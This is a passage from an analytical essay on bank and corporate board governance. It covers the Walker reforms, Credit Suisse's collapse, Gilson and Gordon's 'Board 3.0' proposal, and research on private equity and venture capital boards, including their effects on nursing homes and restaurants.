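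Walker traced many banks' critical failures to poor information, poor analytical tools and poor judgement about what market events meant for the business. More time does not necessarily fix these problems, because a chair who spends four days a week with executives may only hear the executives' view in more detail. The extra hours help most if the chair uses them to talk to people further down the bank, to the risk officer alone, or to supervisors.

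### What Credit Suisse's board knew

Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank with a global investment banking business, nearly collapsed in March 2023, and UBS took it over in a deal the Swiss authorities helped arrange. Swiss banking law separates supervision from management. Credit Suisse's *Corporate governance* describes a board of directors under a non-executive chair and a separate executive board under the chief executive. The bank therefore already had the division of roles that Walker relied on.

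Credit Suisse's chairs also had much of the experience that reformers worry directors lack. Urs Rohner stepped down in 2021 after reaching a 12-year limit. His successor, António Horta-Osório, had been chief executive of Lloyds, a large British bank. He had earlier worked at Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Santander, according to FX News Group's *António Horta-Osório proposed for election as Chairman of Credit Suisse BoD*. FX News Group's *Credit Suisse shareholders elect two new members to BoD* reports that the board gained a former chief risk officer of Lloyds under him. On paper, Horta-Osório had the financial experience and record of leadership that Walker looked for in a bank chair.

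The hours each chair worked are less certain, but the job can hardly have been part-time by the end. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, normally meets the chair of a large bank twice a year. Its *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) reports monthly talks with Credit Suisse's chair in 2021, and meetings several times a month or even several times a week in 2022. The chair also had five informal meetings with the finance minister or the head of the central bank between October and December 2022, according to *What you need to know about the PUK report* on the Swiss news site bluewin.

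These contacts gave the board a detailed account of the company's weaknesses from people who did not work for its managers, which part-time directors seldom have. Between 2018 and 2022 FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and listed 382 problems for the bank to fix, 113 of them high-risk or critical. Since 2012 it has completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals, and 11 of those 14 took place in 2018 or later. FINMA also sends each large bank a yearly assessment letter and discusses it with the board.

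The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) examines these letters and describes repeated warnings about the bank's strategy, pay, money-laundering controls and executive turnover. FINMA had to repeat some requests over several years. Investors were signalling similar concerns, since the share price, the usual guide for poorly informed directors, had trailed the index of European banks from 2012 onwards.

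Yet the board did not turn the bank round. It adopted one plan after another to shrink the investment bank, and FINMA found that none was carried through consistently. Pay is the clearest example, because boards control it directly. From 2012 to 2022 the bank lost a total of 32.3 billion Swiss francs and paid out 31.7 billion francs in bonuses and other variable pay. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) held the bank's two boards responsible and said they "had defied numerous interventions".

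Both accounts call for some caution. FINMA was defending its own record and had reason to stress how often it had warned the bank. The parliamentary committee's job was to examine the authorities, so it summarised the bank's failings without investigating them fully. But the committee had no stake in protecting FINMA. It questioned whether FINMA's letters had worked and thought FINMA should have issued more formal rulings, yet it still blamed the bank's leaders for the crisis.

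Directors could also have a list of 382 problems without understanding them. Starling Insights notes FINMA's finding that Credit Suisse had defined responsibilities poorly. In such a bank, a chair who asks who is in charge of a risk may not get a clear answer, however long the meeting. Some reported figures were also falsely reassuring. From 2017 FINMA let the parent company use a special adjustment, the regulatory filter, when calculating its capital. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee calculates that without the filter, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen from 10% in late 2019 to 5% by September 2022, far short of the legal minimum. Directors could see a ratio that met the rules and conclude that they had more time than they did.

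Credit Suisse also lacked continuity. Horta-Osório resigned as chair in January 2022, less than a year after taking over. FX News Group's *Credit Suisse Group appoints Axel P. Lehmann as new Chairman* reports that he left after an investigation commissioned by the board and regretted personal actions that had caused the bank difficulties. The bank also had four chief executives between 2015 and 2023. A new chair needs months to learn a bank of that size, and working full time only shortens this period. For this reason, Walker had argued for keeping good non-executives beyond the usual nine years, although Rohner's tenure shows that long service alone is not enough.

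FINMA concluded that it needed stronger powers, including fines and a Swiss version of the Senior Managers Regime. It could not overrule a bank's strategy because of doubts alone, and had to show that the strategy created risks that the bank's capital did not cover. Personal responsibility might have given directors a reason to confront executives sooner. This part of the British reform addresses directors' willingness to challenge executives, not their knowledge. It might also have made them more eager to document their questions than to act on the answers.

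### A chair who lacked the expertise

The Co-operative Bank, a much smaller British lender, is the opposite case. Its chair from 2010 to 2013 was Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and former local councillor with little experience of banking. In 2013 the bank revealed that it was £1.5 billion short of capital. That November, Flowers told a committee of MPs that the bank had about £3 billion of assets, when it had about £47 billion.

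More days at the bank would have done little to help a chair who could be so wrong about its size. Walker had observed that some non-executives struggled even to form the right question. Training or a deputy who knew banking could have made up for some of what Flowers didn't know, but the other directors would still have depended on him to lead the questioning of executives. The Financial Services Authority had approved him as chair in 2010, the year after Walker asked it to question candidates more closely.

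## How Board 3.0 would work

Most of the extra time required by the British reform came from the chair, who still relied on the bank's own staff for figures and analysis. Board 3.0 would spread the work over several directors and give them their own analysts. Gilson and Gordon took the idea from private equity firms. These firms raise money from pension funds and other large investors, buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit a few years later. A company that such a firm owns is called a portfolio company, and its board works very differently from a public company's.

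### The board of a portfolio company

Gilson and Gordon's description draws on interviews with partners at leading private equity firms. The board rarely has more than six members. One or two are "deal" people from the firm, who picked the company and worked out why buying it would pay. One or two are "operators", also from the firm, who closely follow how managers make and carry out strategy. The others are the chief executive and an outside director who knows the industry, perhaps as a former senior executive.

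The operators set the board's agenda based on the business questions that matter most at the time, and they gather the information the board needs. They talk often to the chief executive and the executives one level down, so they can hear about a problem from more than one person. The board meets frequently, sometimes every week. One member from the firm is lead director and can call on all the firm's analysts, who have access to the company's internal data. Senior staff and analysts together spend thousands of hours a year on each company.

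The outside directors of a large public company also work thousands of hours in total, but they mostly read the same papers, while the private equity staff can divide the analysis among themselves. Most portfolio companies are far smaller than an S&P 500 company, so each hour of staff work covers more of the business.

The boards of private equity-owned and public companies both have the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and change the strategy, but private equity directors act for an owner that controls the company, so they do not have to win over thousands of other shareholders. Most of them are in mid-career and have a lot to lose, in money and promotion prospects, if the company does badly.

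Gilson and Gordon model Board 3.0 on private equity boards at their best, but people who have worked under such boards give a more mixed account. At a conference on Board 3.0, transcribed in the Journal of Applied Corporate Finance's *Private Equity* (2021), Yvonne Hao, a co-founder of the private equity firm Cove Hill Partners, said that private equity boards spend almost all of their meetings on strategy, operations, people, finance and acquisitions. But she had also seen directors micromanage until staff were demoralised, and others cancel meetings or answer email during them because the company was hitting its targets. Brian Murphy, who had been the main operating executive in more than 20 private equity investments, recalled boards with too many people and too many ideas, few of them connected to what managers were doing.

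Gilson and Gordon think the board explains part of private equity's success because public companies have already copied much of the rest. Early buyouts made money by breaking up conglomerates and by loading companies with debt, which forced managers to pay out spare cash. Public companies then paid out cash and sold unrelated businesses themselves, partly to avoid a buyout, yet private equity kept growing. Public companies could not so easily copy a structure in which operating managers report directly to a board that represents the largest investors. The argument is plausible, but it depends partly on how good private equity's returns are, which researchers dispute.

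### The parts of Board 3.0

Gilson and Gordon would keep ordinary independent directors and add some 3.0 directors to the same board. The ordinary directors would still run the audit committee and the other compliance committees. They would also serve on special committees, which boards set up for matters such as a lawsuit brought on the company's behalf.

The 3.0 directors would form a new Strategy Review Committee to evaluate management's strategy and its day-to-day running of the company. Gilson and Gordon do not say how many there should be. Three or four would match the usual size of a board committee.

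A strategic analysis office inside the company would support the 3.0 directors in dealing with management. Gilson and Gordon also leave its size open, but five full-time analysts would work about 10,000 hours a year, three times as many as 11 ordinary directors combined. Because the analysts would be permanent, they could compare this year's forecasts with what managers promised three years ago. If the office needed help, the 3.0 directors could hire outside consultants, which makes sense for one-off questions such as the value of a foreign competitor. Gilson and Gordon do not explain who would hire or promote the analysts. An analyst who hopes to work for the finance chief next may be reluctant to challenge the chief's forecasts.

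The company would pay 3.0 directors mainly in shares that they must hold for a long time, with private equity directors' pay as a guide to the amount. Part of the case for 3.0 directors is that the share price can be wrong, which makes it a flawed basis for their pay. Long holding periods solve this problem if they last until investors can see whether the strategy worked. If a drug takes nine years to develop and directors can sell after four, their pay will still depend on what the market thinks of an unfinished project.

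Gilson and Gordon want mid-career directors, because a 45-year-old can use a reputation for improving companies to get the next job. They would also limit how long a 3.0 director can stay at one company. A limit reduces the risk of capture, in which directors come to serve the managers they are supposed to check, and sends directors back to the job market, where their reputation counts. But it also removes them when they know the company best, which is why Walker had wanted British banks to keep good non-executives for longer.

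Gordon was still worried about capture in 2021, when he asked in the Journal of Applied Corporate Finance transcript whether a fully engaged director might become too committed to the managers and their strategy to judge them. Stephen Fraidin, a corporate lawyer, answered that knowing one company well had enabled him to get its chief executive replaced. Edward Rock, a law professor at New York University, said nobody worries about Warren Buffett being captured when he joins a board, because he has so much money in the company. A 3.0 director would have a large share award but a far smaller stake than Buffett's, so Rock's answer only partly applies.

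| | Private equity board | Board 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The private equity firm, as owner | All the shareholders |
| Who examines strategy | Deal people and operators | 3.0 directors |
| Who sets the agenda | Operators | Left open |
| Where the analysts work | At the private equity firm | At the company |
| What directors can gain | Profit from the sale, and promotion | Long-term shares, and reputation |
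| When directors leave | Usually when the firm sells | At the end of a fixed term |

The most important change is who employs the analysts. At a private equity firm they work for the owner and can be blunt about a portfolio company's managers. In Board 3.0 they would work for the company they examine. Control of the agenda matters too. Sandra Wijnberg, a director of several public companies, told the conference that good governance depends on the board, not management, setting the agenda. If the chief executive and the corporate secretary still decided what the full board discusses, the Strategy Review Committee could finish a critical study and get little time to present it.

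### Following one disputed strategy

Suppose a company that makes medical scanners wants to spend $500 million a year for four years on a new type of machine, and has to keep the details secret. Managers expect the machine to earn $500 million a year for the next ten years. Money that arrives later is worth less, and if the company discounts it at 10% a year, the plan is worth about $500 million more than it costs.

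Investors see the spending but not the machine, and the share price falls behind competitors'. An activist hedge fund asks shareholders to elect new directors who will cancel the project and pay out the cash. An ordinary board would have little evidence except management's forecast, which favours the project, and the share price, which counts against it.

The 3.0 directors would first ask which assumptions the forecast depends on. Suppose the most important is that competitors will need five years to match the machine. The strategic analysis office would talk to the company's engineers and look at how quickly competitors caught up with earlier products. The committee might also hire consultants to find out what hospitals would pay. If the analysts concluded that competitors could catch up in three years, the profit would fall to about $350 million a year. The project needs roughly $380 million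 a year to break even, so it would lose about $100 million in today's money.

The 3.0 directors would take these results to the managers, who might point out a mistake or have a good answer. The full board would then decide, since Gilson and Gordon do not give the committee power to change the strategy by itself. The board could back the project, cancel it or approve it in stages, for example by releasing the first $500 million and making the rest depend on a working prototype and new evidence about competitors.

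The 3.0 directors could then explain the decision to the large investors whose votes will settle the contest. They could not describe the machine, but they could say that their own analysts had tested the forecast and that the board had attached conditions. If the analysis had been much less favorable, these directors could have told managers to take the activist's proposal seriously, and the board could have replaced a chief executive who refused.

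Gilson and Gordon want the directors to be able to do either. They think managers are at least as likely as the market to misjudge a strategy, through what they call "hyperopia": managers keep investing in a failing plan because success always seems a few years away.

The process is weakest when the analysts talk to the engineers. An engineer who says that competitors will need only three years is contradicting the forecast of a chief executive who still has power over her career. In a portfolio company, she would be talking to people who represent the owner. Board 3.0 would need a way to protect her, or the analysts may hear the same optimistic forecast as the board.

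### Three ways to adopt it

The chief executive could propose the model. Gilson and Gordon expect this when managers are pursuing a strategy they think the market will undervalue, because 3.0 directors could vouch for it to investors. Inviting them would also signal the chief executive's confidence, since they would have the access to find any flaws. But the signal is credible only if the new directors are likely to be tough, because a chief executive with a weak strategy could propose Board 3.0 and then suggest three friendly candidates.

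The board's lead director or nominating committee could also start the process, perhaps because they believe that an activist will stop the company from following its best strategy or that the business has become too complicated for them to oversee.

The last possibility is that a company adopts Board 3.0 in a settlement with an activist. Some activist funds lack the analysts to follow a company for years after their candidates join the board, so a fund that wanted a more lasting change could ask for a version of Board 3.0 fitted to the company.

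A company whose managers have the most to hide is unlikely to adopt the model by the first route. The second depends on directors admitting that they cannot do the job, and directors who lack information may not know what they are missing. The settlement is the only route that can begin against management's wishes, but activists generally choose companies whose shares have done badly. A company with a serious hidden problem and a rising share price would probably not adopt the model by any of the three routes.

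### Why investors might trust 3.0 directors

A 3.0 director's support for a secret strategy is useful only if investors trust it. Gilson and Gordon think that disclosure, followed by several years of observation, would make the system "self-certifying". The company would publish the committee's charter and resources, and the directors' pay and past records. Large fund managers, who are reluctant to get involved in business decisions, could judge these without forming a view on the strategy itself.

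They compare management to a dog on a leash and ask how much leash investors should allow when the share price signals trouble. Board 3.0 might persuade investors to allow more, but not indefinitely.

The closest real example involved an investor with much more at stake than a 3.0 director would have. In 2014 the activist fund Trian bought 2.5% of the bank BNY Mellon for $1.05 billion without consulting its managers, and one of Trian's partners, Ed Garden, later joined the board. When another hedge fund, Marcato, called for the chief executive's dismissal, Trian defended him, saying that it had studied the strategy closely and had its own money at risk. Marcato failed to persuade the big fund managers. Rock, who told the story at the 2021 conference, calls this "validation capital" and says that the fund ValueAct did something similar at Microsoft.

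Rock was "doubtful" that an ordinary outside director without an investment like Trian's would become as credible as Garden, even if the director could hire one consulting firm while managers hired another. Board 3.0 would give directors more than that, including permanent analysts and large share awards. But Trian had bought its shares at the market price and could lose money from the first day, whereas a director who receives shares as pay loses only part of a reward if the strategy fails.

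### A private equity firm as a shareholder

Gilson and Gordon also describe a version that would bring in such an investor. A private equity firm would buy a fairly large stake in a public company and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price and become valuable if the share price rises. A special class of shares would let the firm elect some of the directors for a set period. The company could redeem these shares at the end of the period, when the two sides could renew, change or end the arrangement. In a stronger version, the firm would elect a majority of the board.

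This would save the company from setting up a strategic analysis office and finding suitable directors, because the private equity firm already has both. The analysts would also work for an investor rather than for the company under review. According to Gilson and Gordon, several private equity managers expressed "some sympathy" with the idea in interviews.

They expect the firm to be patient because investors in its funds commit their money for about ten years, much longer than investors in hedge funds, though individual investments are shorter. Gabrielle Sulzberger, who has served on both kinds of board, told the conference that part of a private equity director's job is planning the sale, and that something may have gone wrong if the director is still there after three or four years. She thought public company directors, who often stay for five to ten years, had interests closer to those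 of long-term shareholders. Gilson, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Millstein Center-ECGI Conference*, report that another panelist argued the opposite, that having to prepare for a sale makes managers think about the long term, presumably because a buyer pays for the company's future profits.

The other shareholders' interests may also differ from the private equity firm's. In a study group convened by Japan's economy ministry, METI, one member was willing to accept directors chosen by institutional investors but did not want such a director to dismiss a chief executive for that investor's private benefit. The member added that the director may also owe duties to the investor's own shareholders. The risk is greater when the private equity firm elects a majority of the board, because the other shareholders would then be relying on its goodwill and on the courts.

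### Which companies it would suit

Companies that adopted Board 3.0 would have to pay for directors and analysts, and there could be friction if the 3.0 directors questioned the chief executive's plans. Gilson and Gordon therefore want it to be optional, for companies whose plans are hard for outsiders to understand or whose operations are especially complex. They mention banks in particular, because a failure there hurts the economy as well as shareholders.

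Gilson and Gordon see Board 3.0 as a middle course between two more drastic ways of dealing with impatient investors. Technology founders often keep shares with extra votes, which protect them from activists but also from correction when they are wrong. Some companies instead leave the stock market by selling themselves to private equity, which closes the investment to ordinary savers.

Gilson and Gordon's 2020 article revises the 2019 paper, keeping the design and most of the argument. They updated the JPMorgan figures, added the point about ten-year funds and dropped the section criticising outsourced boards. They were also firmer that the model should not come from "a legal or regulatory mandate" or become fixed as best practice. Gordon repeated this at a 2021 event, saying the aim was to "inject optionality" into the current model. At the same event, Gilson put more weight on a lead director,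 whom a chief executive can telephone, while a memo to the whole board has to go through the company's lawyers and comes out guarded and late.

No public company is known to have adopted the whole package, but there are partial parallels. METI's *「稼ぐ力」の強化に向けたコーポレートガバナンスガイダンス* (2025), draft guidance on corporate governance and profitability, lists a Japanese company with a strategy review committee under an outside director. It also lists a company whose president chairs the strategy committee, so a committee's name is little guide to who is overseeing whom.

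Several directors at the 2021 conference thought American boards had already moved much of the way to Board 3.0. Les Brun, lead director of the drug company Merck, placed himself at "board 2.75", and others agreed that retired private equity partners were bringing their habits to public boards. Gordon found the idea provocative but was not convinced. He said activists still win so many campaigns that institutional investors evidently do not trust boards when they defend their managers. The directors had described better habits, such as extra days for strategy and meetings with staff below the top executives, but none described a permanent office of analysts working for a few directors, the most distinctive part of the design.

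### Safety stays with the ordinary directors

The 3.0 directors would have more time, better information and more help than the other directors. Gilson and Gordon propose that they use these on strategy and operating performance, while compliance stays with the ordinary directors. Product safety usually reaches a board as a matter of compliance or risk, so it would fall to the ordinary directors, who would have the least time. Their load is already growing. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) describes two decades in which regulators have asked boards to oversee one subject after another, including cybersecurity, money laundering and climate risk.

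Wells Fargo, an example Gilson and Gordon added in their 2020 article, shows the difficulty. The bank came out of the 2008 crisis with a reputation for good oversight, but it turned out to have defrauded its customers on a large scale. To meet sales targets, staff had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Under Board 3.0, the ordinary directors would handle fraud against customers as a compliance matter. The 3.0 directors might still have found it by accident, because a good analyst studying the sales strategy would ask why so many new accounts were empty.

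A company could give the Strategy Review Committee a wider remit and put safety engineers in its office. Gilson and Gordon's model would allow this, but the directors' pay would also need to change. A director paid in shares gains from safety only if an accident would hurt the company's value before she can sell them. If a product mainly endangers people who are not its customers, a director with a large share award may have more reason than an ordinary director to approve its release.

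## Evidence from private equity and venture capital boards

Gilson and Gordon think private equity owes part of its success to its boards. Many studies compare private equity-owned companies with public ones, but few can isolate the board's effect, because a buyout brings a single owner, heavy debt and large stakes for executives at the same time. The private equity firm also chose the company, perhaps because it expected profits to rise under any owner. Board 3.0 would give a public company better-informed directors and analysts without the single owner or the debt, so the success of buyouts is only weak evidence for Board 3.0.

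### Directors who had served on both kinds of board

Acharya, Kehoe and Reyner interviewed 20 chairs and chief executives for *Private Equity vs PLC Boards in the U.K.* (2008). All had served both at large listed British companies and at companies owned by private equity firms, typically worth more than £500 million. They scored each kind of board from 1 (poor) to 5 (world class).

| Average score | Private equity board | Listed company board |
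|---|---|---|
| Overall effectiveness | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Strategic leadership | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Managing performance | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Relations with investors and others | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Developing managers, succession | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Audit, compliance and risk | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Three-quarters of the interviewees thought private equity boards clearly added more value, and none thought listed boards did. But listed boards scored higher on compliance and risk, and on developing managers. One interviewee called private equity's interest in management development "frustratingly narrow". Private equity firms usually plan to sell within three to five years, so they gain little from training people who might run the company in ten years.

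Non-executive directors spent an average of 54 days a year on a private equity board, compared with 19 on a listed company's board. Formal meetings took 16 or 17 days on both. Nearly all the extra time went on visits, calls and conversations with managers, which took about 37 days a year at private equity-owned companies and three at listed ones. Chairs spent more time at listed companies, 90 days a year compared with 70 under private equity. Most of the extra hours from Walker's reform of British banks came from the chair, whereas the interviews behind these figures suggest that the shortage was among the other directors.

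Directors of listed companies have since closed some of the gap in hours. The private equity directors' 54 days come to about 430 hours, and US directors now report more than 300. But extra time spent reading longer board papers does not give them what the private equity directors gained from talking to managers.

The interviews have obvious weaknesses. There were only 20, and they took place after several years of cheap credit that had made buyouts look good. One of the three researchers had founded the European private equity practice of the consultancy McKinsey, and another worked for a firm that recruits directors. The interviewees also disagreed about how much the ownership structure contributed to a board's effectiveness, with 35% calling it critical, 30% important and 35% only somewhat helpful. Acharya and colleagues take this as a sign that listed boards could copy much of what works.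 That is a reasonable guess, but the interviewees were judging from experience of boards that had a private equity owner.

Private equity firms describe themselves in similar terms. *What Do Private Equity Firms Say They Do?* (Gompers, Kaplan and Mukharlyamov, 2016) surveyed 79 firms that together managed more than $750 billion. The firms ranked better incentives and governance second to higher revenue among the ways they add value to companies. That category combines executives' pay with the work of the board, and the firms have an interest in telling investors that they do more than borrow money.

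### How much of the return comes from debt

Debt can make an owner's return much higher than the rise in the company's value. Suppose a private equity firm buys a company for £100 million, using £30 million of its investors' money and £70 million borrowed at 5%. A year later the company is worth 10% more. After repaying the loan with interest, £73.5 million in total, the firm has £36.5 million left, a gain of about 22% on its investors' money. If similar listed companies gained 6%, excluding the effect of their own debt, the company beat them by four percentage points, and the rest of the 22% came from debt and a rising sector.

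*Corporate Governance and Value Creation* (Acharya, Gottschalg and colleagues, 2011) breaks down the returns on 395 deals that 37 large private equity firms made in Western Europe between 1991 and 2007. The average return was 56.1% a year before fees. About half of it came from debt, 19.8 percentage points (roughly a third) from outperforming similar listed companies, and the rest from sector growth. The companies' profit margins rose by about 0.4 percentage points a year more than their sector's median.

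The researchers checked whether the private equity firms had simply picked companies that were already improving. Before the purchase, the companies' sales and profitability had followed much the same path as the rest of their sector, although only a small number of deals had more than two years of earlier accounts. The researchers could not rule out that the firms foresaw good fortune that the accounts did not yet show, but they thought it unlikely because a firm would have had to know more about the future than the seller and every rival bidder.

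These results suggest that debt and luck do not explain everything, but the 19.8 points cover everything else an owner does, including hiring new managers and paying them differently. The study's comparison of the partners who led the deals is more relevant to boards. Former consultants and industry managers did better at improving a company from within, while former bankers and accountants did better when the plan relied on buying other companies. A company that wanted 3.0 directors might therefore need to match them to its strategy. However, private equity firms presumably give partners the deals that suit them, so a partner's background may not cause the difference.

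The sample also consists of large, established firms. The researchers cite earlier work by Kaplan and Schoar on 746 private equity funds, in which the median fund returned about 80% as much as the S&P 500 after fees. The median for the large, mature firms was 150% of the S&P 500's return. Fees explain some of the ordinary funds' poor returns, since a firm can improve a company and keep the gain through its fees. But the sample's results may not apply to a public company that copies an ordinary private equity firm.

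### How informed directors treat a chief executive

If private equity directors know more than part-time directors, they should be slower to dismiss a chief executive for one bad year. Cornelli and Karakaş (2022) tested this in *CEO Turnover in LBOs*, using 88 buyouts of listed British companies between 1998 and 2003.

The average board lost one of its 6.5 directors in the buyout. The private equity firms' own people took a third of the seats, mostly from outside directors, whose share fell from more than 40% to less than 20%. The chief executive changed during the takeover in 46 of the 88 deals, which Cornelli and Karakaş attribute to the new owner's preferences and not to monitoring by the board.

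After the buyouts, 9.2% of chief executives left each year, down from 14.5% before. The rate over the same period was 14.4% at similar companies that stayed on the stock market. A fall in the previous year's profit margin also became a weaker predictor of a change of chief executive, especially at companies that had replaced theirs during the takeover. The figures count all departures, not only dismissals, but they fit Gilson and Gordon's view that well-informed directors can support a manager through a period of poor results.

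This study partly separates involvement from ownership. The private equity firms held 90% to 100% of the shares and could control the company whether they took one board seat or five, so Cornelli and Karakaş used the share of seats to measure how closely a firm was involved. Turnover fell further, and operating performance generally improved more, where the firms took more seats. The performance result is based on only 57 to 67 companies, depending on the performance measure.

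Private equity firms took more board seats at difficult companies, where chief executives are more likely to leave anyway, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the seats with the effect of the difficulty. Cornelli and Karakaş therefore predicted the firm's involvement from the share of outside directors on the board before the buyout, which tends to be higher at complex businesses. They assumed that a complex business stays complex after a buyout, so complexity should not by itself make chief executive turnover rise or fall.

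That assumption is open to doubt. Earlier studies that they cite found that boards with more outside directors respond more strongly to poor results. Chief executive turnover may have fallen most at companies with many outside directors because those directors left. Board 3.0 would keep its outside directors, and they might still want to dismiss a chief executive whom the 3.0 directors had learned to trust.

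*Inside SMBOs' Boards* (Zhou, 2015) studied British secondary buyouts, in which a company that has already been through one buyout gets new owners. These companies already had concentrated ownership, so differences linked to their boards are less likely to reflect a shift from dispersed to concentrated ownership. Companies with more private equity directors tended to be more profitable and productive and to grow faster. But private equity firms may appoint more directors where they expect growth, so the results are hard to interpret without knowing why the directors were appointed.

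### Information and the power to act on it

*Monitoring Managers* (Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist, 2012) uses much better information about what directors knew. It covers 473 private equity-backed companies in 19 formerly communist countries over 18 years. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which had invested in the funds, held six-monthly summaries of what each board had learned and concluded. These included hard information, such as whether the company had met agreed targets, and soft information, such as directors' views of the chief executive's competence.

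Soft information played a much larger part in dismissals. Boards dismissed chief executives when what they had learned raised doubts about the person's ability, not for bad luck or for decisions that were reasonable at the time but turned out badly.

The countries had also changed their laws at different times. At first only a majority vote of shareholders could remove a chief executive, but many countries later gave boards that power. Boards dismissed about 3% of chief executives a year before the change and more than 13% afterwards. After the researchers controlled for what the boards knew and for economic conditions, the likelihood of dismissal roughly doubled. Dismissals also became twice as sensitive to soft information, while missed targets had no more influence than before.

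Companies that dismiss their chief executives are usually in trouble, so a simple comparison shows no improvement afterwards, and even some decline. Cornelli and colleagues instead looked at the additional dismissals that the new laws made possible, which did not depend on a company's own condition. On one measure, dismissing the chief executive nearly doubled a company's chance of success.

The funds usually held minority stakes, so this kind of oversight does not require owning the whole company. A majority stake made a difference only where the board lacked the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. Boards of public companies in the US and Britain already have that power but, in Gilson and Gordon's account, lack the soft information. This is the most encouraging result for Board 3.0, but every company in the study had a large investor on its board with money at risk, and Cornelli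 and colleagues doubt that boards without one are as well motivated to monitor.

### Venture capitalists and the cost of a visit

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and often take seats on their boards. Lerner (1995), in *Venture Capitalists and the Oversight of Private Firms*, reasoned that if venture capitalists monitor managers, they should become more involved when a company most needs oversight. Their representation on the board increased around the time a chief executive left, while the number of other outside directors stayed the same. They were also much more likely to serve on the boards of nearby companies, presumably because those are easier to oversee.

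The finding shows that venture capitalists respond to trouble, but not that companies do better as a result. Some may have joined the board to remove the chief executive. The finding also does not separate the effect of their attention from that of their stake, which gives them more reason than other outside directors to protect the investment.

*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, uses the link with distance to get round these problems. When an airline opens a direct route between a venture capital firm's city and that of a company it has already invested in, visits become easier. The investor chose the company before the route opened, and the route does not change its stake or legal powers. If the company then does better, the most likely reason is that the investor is spending more time there.

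The study covered nearly 23,000 startups and more than 3,000 venture capital firms over 30 years, according to MIT News, and accounted for regional booms that might both attract airlines and help startups. After the new routes opened, companies became more innovative and were more likely to reach a successful exit, in which investors could sell their stakes at a profit, for example through a stock market listing. In a survey by the researchers, almost 90% of venture capitalists said that direct flights increased their contact with companies and managers and helped them understand what the companies were doing.

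Of all these studies, this one does the most to isolate the effect of attention, and it supports the idea that a director who visits often is more useful than one who reads papers. But an investor who visits a startup may help it hire an engineer or find a customer, which is very different from checking up on managers. A young company with 30 employees also has more to gain from such help than a bank with 250,000. And the direct flights made visits easier for people who already had strong reasons to go, so the study provides little evidence about whether a part-time director with a small stake would use them.

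Startup shareholders do not have a single aim either. *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (2025) points out that the two main groups, founders and venture capitalists, gain differently from board decisions. Suppose a venture capital firm has invested $40 million and has the right to be repaid first. If a buyer offers $50 million, the firm recovers its investment and the founders get at most $10 million. The firm may want to accept while the founders want to keep going, even if both know the company equally well. Better information would not settle that dispute, and a 3.0 director could face a similar one between shareholders who want to sell soon and those who plan to stay.

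### Venture capitalists on the boards of public companies

The closest thing to a trial of Board 3.0 is when public companies appoint private equity or venture capital investors to ordinary board seats. Celikyurt, Sevilir and Shivdasani (2014), in *Venture Capitalists on Boards of Mature Public Firms*, followed companies that appointed venture capitalists as directors long after going public, including some that had never had venture capital backing. After the appointments, the companies spent more on research relative to their size, produced more innovations and improved their operating performance. Their share prices tended to rise when they announced the appointments.

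The companies also made more deals with businesses that venture capitalists had backed. Investors reacted better to these acquisitions after a venture capitalist joined the board than before, which suggests that the director's knowledge of the market was useful, although a director might also encourage such deals to help friends who want to sell.

None of these companies had a private equity owner or took on buyout debt because of the appointment, and the new directors had one vote each, like their colleagues. This avoids several problems with buyout studies, but selection is a bigger problem here. A company that has decided to spend more on research has good reason to seek a director who knows about startups, and the spending might have risen without the appointment. The experiment also leaves out most of Board 3.0's distinctive features, since an ordinary board seat comes with no analysts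 and no committee to review strategy. It offers some evidence that these directors' skills are useful at public companies, but whether a permanent staff would add to them is still untested.

### Nursing homes and restaurants

The studies discussed so far all measure a board's effect on the company and its investors. Two others measured the effect of private equity ownership on customers' health and found opposite results.

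Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, used records of individual patients in US nursing homes. Private equity-owned homes took in healthier patients on average, so a plain comparison of death rates would have made these homes look safer than they were. The researchers corrected for this using the distance between patients' homes and the nursing homes, because people tend to go somewhere nearby for reasons unrelated to who owns it. Going to a private equity-owned home raised the chance of dying within 90 days by 11%. Nurse staffing, compliance with care standards and measures of patients' wellbeing all got worse, which helps to explain the increase in deaths.

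Bernstein and Sheen (2016), in *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts*, studied health inspections of Florida restaurants from 2002 to 2012. Restaurants committed fewer violations after private equity firms bought their chains, with the greatest improvement in the violations most dangerous to customers. Hygiene improved at chain-owned restaurants, which the private equity firm controlled directly, compared with franchised restaurants of the same brand. A general improvement in the brand's reputation or menu therefore cannot explain the result.

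Neither study measured the board separately from the owner, but the contrast is useful because private equity firms brought similar skills and incentives to both industries. The industries differ in who notices poor safety and what it costs the owner. A restaurant customer who gets ill can eat elsewhere and tell other people, and an inspector can close the kitchen. Much of good hygiene is also cheap because it depends on training and routine, and a manager who runs a kitchen well will probably keep it clean.

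Nurses are one of a nursing home's largest costs, so cutting their hours raises profit at once. Patients are often too ill to compare homes or move out, and government programmes pay many of the bills. Families cannot easily tell whether an elderly patient who died would have lived with better care. Debt may have added to the pressure to cut, because interest payments leave less money for staff. Board 3.0 would not bring that debt, but more skilful oversight of costs would not help patients if it meant cutting nurses' hours.

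The British interviewees scored private equity boards lower on compliance but thought these boards understood and managed operational risks better than listed boards did. Skill alone does not determine how a company treats safety, though, and the industry matters as much as the kind of owner. Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, in *The (Heterogenous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (2025), likewise stress how much the economic effects of US buyouts vary.

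A nursing home's directors would also have had trouble noticing the additional deaths. If 15 of every 100 patients would die within 90 days in an average home, an 11% increase means fewer than two more deaths per 100 patients, and at a home that admits healthier patients the total might not rise. The monthly accounts would show the savings on staff exactly. To find the harm, the researchers had to link government records from many homes and correct for differences between patients. A board could commission similar work, but it would need people with the skill and access to do it, and managers who had cut the nurses' hours would have little reason to provide either.

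## Staff who work for the board

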